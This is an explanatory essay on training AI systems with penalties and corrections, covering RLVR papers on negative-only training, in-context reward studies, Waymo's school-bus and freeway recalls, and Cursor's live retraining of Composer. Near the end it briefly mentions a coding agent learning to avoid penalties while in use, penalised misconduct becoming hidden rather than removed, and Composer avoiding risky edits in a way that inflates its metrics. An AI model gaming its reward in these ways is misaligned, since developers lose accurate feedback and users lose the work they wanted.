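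In a real network the logits also share weights, so it can be harder to predict where the freed probability will go. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studied training on pairs of answers, which aims to make a model prefer one answer to the other. When the two were similar in meaning, the preferred answer sometimes became less likely too, and the words that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of it. Similarly, the toy car drove past lawful bays because the right action shared features with the wrong one.

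### Better at mathematics without a single reward

A language model makes a choice like the car's for each token, or word-piece, of its answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and gives every token in the response the same score, +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Normally the model learns from both kinds of answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones.

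The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with eight attempts at each problem per round. They then tested the models on other MATH problems and on two American mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, they made n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

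1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows whether the model can still find a right answer at all. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were as follows. PPO is a standard method that learns from right and wrong answers together.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
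|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their usual size | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on wrong answers alone did nearly as well as the standard method on the first attempt, with no loss in performance at 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems, which is weak evidence of a difference.

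Zhu and colleagues explain the result by how each update changes the model's token probabilities. A reward raises the probability of the tokens in one correct answer and lowers that of all the alternatives, including other correct ones. A penalty lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer and raises that of the alternatives, mostly those the model already considered likely. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it stop too. They also count the factor (1 − p), which weakens the penalty on tokens the model is confident in, as an advantage, because wrong answers contain plenty of ordinary grammar that the model should not unlearn. That is fair, but the factor also weakens the penalty on confident errors.

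This resembles the car example when B is usually right. Before the penalties, the model already solved 63% of the MATH problems on the first attempt and 97% within 256 attempts, so taking probability away from a wrong answer had a good chance of moving it to a correct one. The results for Qwen3-4B fit this explanation. In its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length, it scores 94.5% on MATH. With that mode off, training on penalties alone raised its score to 94.0%, while training on rewards alone brought no improvement. The model could evidently do the mathematics already, and the penalties made it do so without the thinking mode as well.

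### Other models and other tasks

If that reading is right, penalties alone should fail where the model has no good second choice. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics and on logic puzzles that the models could hardly solve. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, puzzles | Llama, puzzles |
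|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Both | 71.0 | 42.6 | 21.0 |

Training with penalties alone did not improve the models' performance on the puzzles, presumably because thousands of penalties for wrong solutions only moved the models from one wrong solution to another. Rewards alone worked much better, even though the models could rarely earn one at first, and combining rewards with penalties worked better still.

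In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen random rewards, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it to 57.0%. Almost any training may therefore produce much of the improvement on this benchmark, with little learning from the feedback. Random rewards did not help Llama on the same problems.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the split on three models. On a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, penalties alone helped, though less than penalties and rewards together. On a model already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger system, penalties alone and rewards alone each made reasoning worse. A general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress on penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text.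 Tang and colleagues attribute this to the penalties repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens, until irrelevant ones became likely enough to appear. When trained on rewards alone, the same model learned to guess answers without working them out.

Penalties did have one advantage. Models trained on wrong answers improved more slowly on the training problems than models trained on right answers, but did better on problems held back for testing. Performance on new problems matters more for a correction that has to work on near variants.

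Training on penalties is also unstable. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, and that adding the small reward for right answers prevented the decline. *NGRPO* (2025) found that the same mixture, −1 for wrong answers and +0.1 for right ones, can easily make training collapse. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs with identical settings in which penalties outweighed rewards. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78, so a single run isn't enough to judge whether the method is stable.

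Reports that training hurts pass@k also call for caution. Several researchers had found that trained models beat their untrained versions on the first attempt but lose to them when both get hundreds of attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) re-examined nine public models and found that only one narrowly met a proper statistical test for such a reversal, and none did after correction for multiple comparisons. Limits on answer length can create or hide the effect, because untrained models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit before finishing. Theory still gives some reason to expect training to worsen performance on some problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift among solution strategies that different problems share. It proves that once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises average first-attempt accuracy must lower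 it on at least one problem.

### Negative feedback in the prompt

All these experiments changed the models' weights. A user's rebuke only adds text to the prompt, so the results don't show whether a model with frozen weights learns from it.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which models sorted bank customers' messages into the same 77 categories that Grassi later used. The prompt contained earlier messages, the model's guesses and a comment on whether each guess was right. When it contained only the correct guesses, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.2% to 64.8%. When it contained only the wrong ones, each marked as wrong, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 6.0%. With both kinds, accuracy ended at 18.4%.

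The model failed to improve partly because a negative comment reveals so little. If all 77 categories are equally likely, learning the right one gives log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits of information, while learning that one particular category is wrong gives log₂(77/76), or about 0.02 bits. This doesn't explain why the model got worse. Monea and colleagues also tried showing the model a random selection of its past guesses each time. Its accuracy was 21.4% when it saw only wrong guesses marked as wrong, compared with 30.8% when it saw both right and wrong guesses without comments. They concluded that models don't learn implicitly from their mistakes but might learn by reasoning about them explicitly.

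*Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that when a frozen model improves over repeated attempts, the best explanation is that the network runs some reinforcement-learning algorithm as it processes the prompt. If so, false rewards should make the model perform worse.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, showed models their own earlier attempts at the same programming problem or simulated science task, together with the scores. The models improved with experience, but they improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, replaced them with random numbers or left them out. In another test with six models and a fixed set of earlier attempts, true scores led to better results than both random and reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

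This seems to conflict with the experiments on bank messages, where removing or reversing the feedback eliminated most of the learning. The difference is probably due to the tasks. An earlier attempt at the same program contains useful code whatever its score, but a guessed category is of little use without feedback on whether it was right.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated its worst attempt at a programming problem. They sampled 500 new answers under each condition.

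| What the prompt contained | Answers that repeated the worst attempt |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% |
| Ten earlier attempts, no scores | 3.1% |
| The same attempts with their true scores | 2.5% |
| The same attempts, all scored zero | 2.3% |
| The attempts and their scores, with an instruction to try something different | 2.4% |
| A written summary of what had gone wrong | 0.5% |

Showing a model a failed attempt made it more likely to repeat that attempt, and attaching a low score reduced this effect only slightly. A model that saw the attempt labelled as a failure was still more than three times as likely to repeat it as a model that never saw it. Telling the model to do something else barely reduced the repetition. Giving it a summary of the errors without the failed programs avoided the problem.

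The models in this study were small or mid-sized, and larger ones may well do better. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) notes that negative examples in a prompt depend on the model's existing ability to follow instructions and reason. Models do not always ignore negative numbers. In simple games of repeated choice, *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that models tried more alternatives when rewards were negative than when they were positive but formally equivalent, although the experiments had few repetitions. A penalty should make a model try something else, but the model still has to find the right alternative by itself.

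### When penalties alone are enough

The experiments suggest that training on penalties alone works only if the model already gives a good answer fairly often and its mistakes can be caught easily and reliably. Programming can meet both conditions. Two or three tests may miss a mistake, but a program that fails any of them is certainly wrong.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, built a training method for this situation. In their programming benchmarks, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the few public tests were actually wrong, so rewarding every pass would reward many faulty programs. Their method never rewards a pass. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the method penalises those that fail, with two safeguards:

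- The penalty fades once the failed answer has become less likely than it was before training.
- The method multiplies the penalty by the share of the 16 attempts that passed. If none passed, it skips the problem, because there is no sign that the freed probability would go anywhere useful.

Qwen3-4B was trained only on penalties, using one set of programming problems, and tested on three others. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 29.5% on average, compared with 23.7% before training. GRPO, a standard method that also rewards passes, reached 23.3%, so what the model learned from it did not carry over to the new problems. GRPO also increased the share of wrong programs among those that passed the public tests, while training on penalties reduced it. What the model learned from a simpler form of penalty training, without the second safeguard, also carried over, but less well.

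After the penalties, the model could still solve 120 of the 122 training problems it had been able to solve before, plus 40 new ones, when given 512 attempts at each. However, Xu and colleagues had to watch for the instability described above, and they kept the last version saved before the model's choices became too random.

For a deployed system, though, the first attempt usually matters most, and penalties did much less to improve it. On the same problems, they raised first-attempt accuracy only from 25.0% to 26.9%, whereas GRPO raised it to 37.2%. On another set, first-attempt accuracy fell slightly after training with penalties, from 26.0% to 25.3%. Penalties left the model able to produce more good answers over repeated attempts, but a user who asks once would hardly notice. In the mathematics experiments of Zhu and colleagues, however, penalties raised first-attempt accuracy a great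 deal.

The method also depends on how many mistakes the check catches. The public tests caught between 82% and 91% of wrong programs. For competition mathematics, Xu and colleagues had the model check its own solutions for errors, and it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. The method then had almost no advantage over GRPO, scoring 0.9 points higher with one model and 0.5 points lower with the other.

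Most corrections after deployment resemble the mathematics case more than the programming case, because people notice only some of the mistakes. This makes reward hacking possible, and one coding agent learned to avoid penalties while in use. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can reduce the signs more than the misconduct. Developers also have to show the model the right behaviour when nobody can check most of what it does, or when it rarely behaves well to begin with. For example, they can train it on good conduct with the reasons explained.

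## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

A traffic ticket goes to the car's owner and, unlike a training penalty, does not directly change the model's weights. Between August 2025 and early March 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, issued Waymo 25 tickets for driving past stopped school buses, although Waymo had installed a software fix on every car by mid-November. "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us," Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune.

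Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out. The arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus, with red lights flashing, while children get on or off. All 519 of the Austin school district's buses have cameras that film the cars that pass anyway, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor sorts the footage, and the district's police decide which clips show an offence and mail a citation to the car's registered owner. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it receives their citations.

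### Why the cars set off again

The first case to attract federal attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered round the front of the bus, near the students who were getting off, and drove away down the other side past the stop arm. The federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

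Waymo gave its explanation in a filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Two parts of the software had combined badly:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus, as it should.
2. Another part of the software predicted what nearby vehicles were about to do. Waymo had changed the prediction method in its release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new method, the software sometimes wrongly classed the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
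3. An older feature made the car move out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
4. The car therefore drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. When Waymo's engineers changed how the cars predict traffic, they unintentionally changed what the cars do beside a school bus. The fourth test checks for this kind of damage, but here an ordinary update caused it rather than a correction.

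After the fix, the software gives higher priority to staying put for a bus with active signals than to getting out of its way. Waymo did not say whether its engineers retrained a network or wrote a rule. Either way, the new priority can help only when the software recognises that the signals are active.

Koopman disputes Waymo's account of the cause in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. In many of the videos, he objects, the car does not visibly stop or slow down, so it can't have stopped correctly and then proceeded. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, which fits Waymo's explanation quite well. But he also said that some don't stop at all, which is harder to reconcile with it. Waymo's wording covers cars that were "stopped or stopping". Some of the violations probably had another cause, so a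 fix aimed at the priority feature would not have prevented them.

### Tickets, a fix and more tickets

According to the recall report, Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, three days before the first of the citations that the company later linked to the fault. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out the fix without waiting for the next regular release. Koopman thinks that Waymo acted only because of public pressure. The dates don't show whether this is true, because NHTSA had opened its investigation two weeks before the committee decided.

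The tickets may have contributed little. They cost $300 each, so 25 of them would come to $7,500. Pickford pointed out that Waymo paid every one on time, and inferred that the company knew what its cars were doing, as someone there certainly did. But a ticket shows only that a car passed a bus at a certain time and place. At most, it could give engineers a reason to study the car's own records, which they have to do to find out which part of the software was responsible.

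Waymo installed the fix on the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to the school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it and was still in the road. Waymo refused the district's demand that it keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

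Those five violations are poor evidence against the fix because some cars did not have it until 17 November. The last of the 12 citations that Waymo attributes to the fault dates from 14 November. The district had good reason to complain that Waymo reassured it too early, but to judge the fix we have to look at what happened once every car had it.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours collecting data on the buses' light patterns to improve how its cars recognise the signals. This suggests that Waymo no longer thought the priority feature was the whole problem. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. None of these can be explained by a car still waiting for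 its update. We can't tell from the dates whether Waymo had already used the new data.

A safety recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that its product has a safety defect, together with a remedy. Most car recalls require a visit to a garage. Waymo's December recall of 3,067 vehicles required no visits and changed nothing in the cars, because the remedy was software that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the report. The recall did put Waymo's explanation on the public record and give NHTSA a specific remedy to check. The district and Koopman both mention the November update and the recall as if they were two attempts to solve the problem, and Koopman counts the recall as a separate failure.

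### The same act with a different cause

The violation of 12 January 2026 is the best documented, because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, published a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, where company staff view the situation from a distance and advise the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car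 behind it followed.

An officer watching the video from the bus would have seen the same offence in January as in September, with a Waymo stopping for a school bus and then passing it. But the fault that Waymo described in its recall need not have played any part in January. By Waymo's account, the software in September gave too much weight to getting out of the way. The car in January stayed where it was until a person gave it false information, so it could have passed the bus even with the November fix working perfectly.

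This is a near variant in the sense of the second test, and it is hard to say whether the correction failed that test. If Waymo wanted to stop the cars from driving off because they seemed to be in the way, nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this happened again. If Waymo wanted the cars to wait for school buses, as parents surely did, the correction failed. The district's tickets can't be used to tell these two aims apart, because they punish any failure to wait, whatever its cause, and the fix dealt with one cause.

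Waymo could have responded to the January incident in several ways, each of which would have protected against different future mistakes. Better training or clearer video for the remote assistants might also have prevented wrong answers about roadworks or police officers. A rule that no remote answer can override a visible stop arm would have helped only with school buses, and might have left a car stranded behind a bus with a broken arm. Teaching the software to read the bus's signals more reliably would have made it unnecessary to ask an assistant about them in most cases, but would not have prevented bad answers to other questions. Engineers need to know which of these things went wrong, which is a separate question from whether the company, the assistant or the car deserves the blame.

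Some robots learn from moments when a person takes over the controls, but this assistant only supplied information. A wrong answer like this could still do lasting harm if a company used its assistants' answers as training data. A network trained on the "No" would learn that a bus with its arms out does not have active signals. Nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that Waymo trains on these answers.

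Two days later, another incident in Austin involved a bus on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB is still investigating both incidents and the other Austin cases, and has not determined a probable cause. Most of the violations after the fix have no official explanation.

### How much the fix changed

Violations became less frequent after 20 November, so Pickford's remark that the cars were not learning is too harsh if it means that nothing improved. The district counted 19 violations in the roughly thirteen weeks up to that date and six more by early March. The second period had about twelve school weeks, so the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.5. If nothing had changed, a split at least that favourable to the later period would occur by chance only about once in eighty times. Waymo's statement to FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update seems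 fair on these figures, although the cars went on passing buses.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman calculates that Waymo's 24 violations, with about 200 cars in Austin, amount to 12 for every 100 cars, whereas he estimates that only about 1% of the area's human drivers had been caught.

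A robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car, so it meets more buses. But each Waymo car would have had to meet about twelve times as many buses as a private car for Waymo to have been as careful as the average driver at each bus. That seems unlikely, because school buses run when many other people are driving too. The six violations after 20 November work out to 3 for every 100 cars. To match the average driver at that rate, each Waymo car would have had to meet perhaps three or four times as many buses as a private car, which is quite possible. So Waymo's cars were probably worse than people before the fix and may have been about as good afterwards, though these are rough figures and Waymo's Austin service was growing.

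Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that its vehicles have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human benchmarks. This comparison is only weakly relevant, because a car that rarely hits people can still pass buses it should wait for. Waymo noted in its recall report that none of these events led to a collision, but nearly all illegal passes end without one. NHTSA counted 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023, while Austin alone records thousands of illegal passes. A few dozen passes without an injury are therefore very weak evidence about the danger.

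On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is still open, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed.

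According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator stated that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and kept the total confidential. The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Waymo's faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. Nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, including eight or nine months of school. If the cars had passed three buses a month before the fix and one a month after it, most of the incidents would still have come after it. NHTSA would have to publish the number of incidents in each period, and preferably the miles driven, before anyone could calculate whether the rate fell.

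Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not verify this, and *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports it as the company's statement. The claim is at least consistent with Austin's count of 25 tickets in early March. If true, it is good evidence of further improvement, because at the winter rate of one ticket every two weeks, Austin alone would have issued eleven or twelve during the roughly 23 school weeks between March and the query. The chance of no tickets at that rate would be about one in 100,000.

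However, the claim is only about citations, and a car gets none if it passes a bus that has no cameras or does so where the police don't follow up. NHTSA's count may include many such incidents. If the cars really stopped passing buses in March, most of the incidents NHTSA counted must have happened either before the fix or in the three and a half months after it. For most to have happened after the fix, the cars would have had to keep passing buses nearly as often as before, which is not what happened in Austin. Perhaps the fleet did worse in other cities or grew, or perhaps it kept passing buses after March without being ticketed. Waymo has the records that would settle this, and NHTSA can demand them.

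### Do drivers learn from their tickets?

Austin's police compared Waymo unfavourably with human drivers. Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Koopman takes this to mean that 98% "get the message", and concludes that human drivers are more trainable than a Waymo. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because most drivers would not get a second ticket even if the first had no effect on their driving.

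Suppose that drivers never learn, and that each can expect λ tickets in a semester, where λ is an average and may be far below 1. If tickets arrive at random, the share of ticketed drivers who get at least one more in the same semester is

[1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)] / [1 − e^(−λ)],

which for small λ is about λ/2. For this to equal 2%, λ must be about 0.04, or one ticket every 25 semesters. A driver who comes across a stopped school bus every other school day meets about 40 in a semester. Such a driver would need to be caught passing one bus in every 1,000 to have that average, and 98% of ticketed drivers like this would get no second ticket.

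The real average seems to be lower still. If about 1% of Austin's drivers got a ticket, λ is about 0.01, and without any learning only 0.5% of those ticketed should have got another. The police found four times as many repeat offenders. This can happen without tickets making people worse, because some people pass buses more often than others or drive along bus routes every day. For example, if nobody learns from a ticket, a quarter of drivers average 0.04 tickets a semester and the rest never pass a bus, then about 1% of all drivers get a ticket and about 2% of those get another, which matches Austin's figures.

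The same calculation doesn't help Waymo, because the police count tickets by owner and Waymo owns the whole fleet. The table shows how rarely an owner's cars would have to commit the offence for 98% of owners to avoid a second ticket, even if the first ticket didn't change how their cars were driven. The numbers of buses are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale.

| Owner | Stopped buses met in a semester | Rate of ticketed passes needed |
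|---|---|---|
| One driver, a bus every other school day | 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One robotaxi, a bus every school day | 80 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A fleet of 200 robotaxis, each meeting a bus every school day | 16,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

A fleet that illegally passed one stopped school bus in 1,000, the same rate as the driver in the first row, would get about 16 tickets in a semester. It would seem not to learn from tickets, while the driver would seem to have reformed, even though they drive equally well and neither has learned anything. Waymo had received 23 tickets in Austin by the end of December, which on these assumptions is one for every 700 buses.

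The comparison looks very different if we treat each robotaxi as a separate driver. If 24 tickets were assigned at random among 200 cars, about 23 cars would get at least one, and only one or two of those would get a second. Around 94% of the ticketed cars would have a clean record after their first ticket. A police officer could say that these cars, like the human drivers, tend not to reoffend, even though a ticket for one robotaxi does nothing to that car in particular.

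Other evidence that human drivers learn is a little better. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that the district saw between 10,000 and 12,000 violations a year before the camera programme began in 2024, and now sees a little over 7,000, with fewer repeat offenders. That could well be deterrence, which would also affect drivers who have heard about the cameras but never had a ticket. But it is not certain that the number fell. Pickford also spoke in January of more than 7,000 violations, and if all of those dated from the school year that began in August, the full-year total would be at least as high as before. To find out whether drivers learn from their own tickets, the district would need to compare how often the same drivers pass stopped buses before and after their first ticket, allowing for how many they meet.

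The police have a point about the fleet, because one update reaches every car. We could reasonably expect Waymo to improve more after a handful of tickets than the same number of ticketed people would. The right measure is how often the fleet passes a stopped school bus when it meets one, compared before and after an update. Tickets per school week, a rougher measure, fell by about two thirds over the winter.

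### Keeping the cars away

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about eight hours of each school day, which was simpler than improving how they drove. Koopman supports this with a standard idea in the field, the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a company has designed its system to drive. A company can exclude snow or motorways, for instance. Koopman argues that Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses as soon as it knew that its cars handled them badly. Waymo might not have had to stop for eight hours a day, since districts publish their bus stops with estimated times and the cars could have avoided those.

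Waymo declined to restrict its service around school buses but has restricted it for other hazards. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and lists these limits as an interim remedy. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report once it could describe that remedy.

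A restriction like this passes the first test almost by definition, because the cars no longer reach the situation where they made the mistake. It also covers near variants, as long as they fall inside the boundary. But like California's freeway ban, it doesn't change the software, so a car would presumably still drive into a flood that came without a weather warning on a road Waymo had not excluded. Waymo also loses some trips on roads that turn out to be dry.

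Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones again after the company lifted a restriction on freeway driving. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had arranged for the cars to have better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Information about planned closures is little help to a car that misjudges the cones in front of it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

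This time Waymo tried to teach the cars to handle construction zones. According to the amended recall report that NHTSA published in July, the new software recognised these zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the latest recall documents, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

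California's ban followed on 11 November, and a week later Waymo took its cars off freeways throughout the country. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company is still working on the remedy. For now, the cars stay off freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents. The June software may have reduced the number of incidents per mile, but two rounds of teaching had not made the cars reliable enough to return to freeways.

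Restriction works best when a company can predict where a mistake will happen. Freeways are mapped and school buses follow a timetable, but Waymo filed a second recall on the same day for a mistake that was harder to prevent with restrictions. One of its cars was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Officers may direct traffic at any intersection after a crash or power cut, so Waymo could be sure of avoiding them only by taking all its cars off the streets. It updated the software instead, finishing on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

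## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on users' reactions every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its model, Composer, writes and edits code on request, and Cursor trains it by turning programmers' reactions to that work into rewards and penalties. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. Waymo, by comparison, took eight weeks to get a fix into every car after the first school bus incident that its monitoring picked up.

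SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor is now called Grok Build. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026), about a newer model offered in the editor, describes reinforcement learning on many kinds of agent task but doesn't mention live users' reactions. The retraining loop may no longer run, but it is still an unusually well-described case of online learning in a commercial product.

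### From a reaction to a new version

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

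0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which means Tab had mostly learned to withhold suggestions they would have rejected.

Composer does longer jobs, but its loop is similar:

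1. Cursor serves the current version to users, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One of them is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
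5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

Developers usually train coding models on simulated tasks. These reproduce the computer quite accurately, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, which is Cursor's main reason for learning from real users.

The cycle has to be short because the training method needs data from the current version. A policy-gradient update estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the average reward over the actions the current policy takes. Once the weights change, the policy acts differently, so older records no longer show its actions in the right proportions. Engineers can reweight those records to compensate, but this soon becomes unreliable as the versions diverge. If the old version took some action once in 1,000 requests and the new one takes it once in ten, each old record of that action has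 to count 100 times, and one reaction from a user in a bad mood can swing the estimate.

Training on old data also makes it easier to push a change too far. Suppose a version asks a clarifying question on 10% of requests and users respond well. Repeated training on those records would keep raising that share. Users might be annoyed by a model that asked half the time, but only data from a newer version could show this.

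Even fresh data is noisy. A programmer may complain because the code is bad, because the request was badly worded or because they are tired. Averaging over more interactions reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many. Cursor therefore needs large batches to make progress, and a company with few users could not easily copy the method.

### Small gains, measured by the company

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

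These are modest improvements. If one response in ten had drawn a dissatisfied message before, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean about 97 such messages per 1,000 responses instead of 100. A test would need roughly 140,000 responses in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. Cursor probably has that many, but it made the measurements itself and published no base rates or margins of error. Users may also have been happier because responses were faster, even if the code was no better.

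The share of edits that persist is also a weak measure because it can rise when the model attempts fewer difficult edits. If users make 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the hard ones, they keep 80 edits out of 100. If the model then avoids five of the hard edits, they keep 78 out of 95, or 82.1%. That is a relative gain of 2.6%, slightly more than Cursor reported, but users have two fewer edits they wanted. Cursor doesn't say whether both versions in its test attempted the same number of edits. This matters because Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits.

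### Two ways to avoid a penalty

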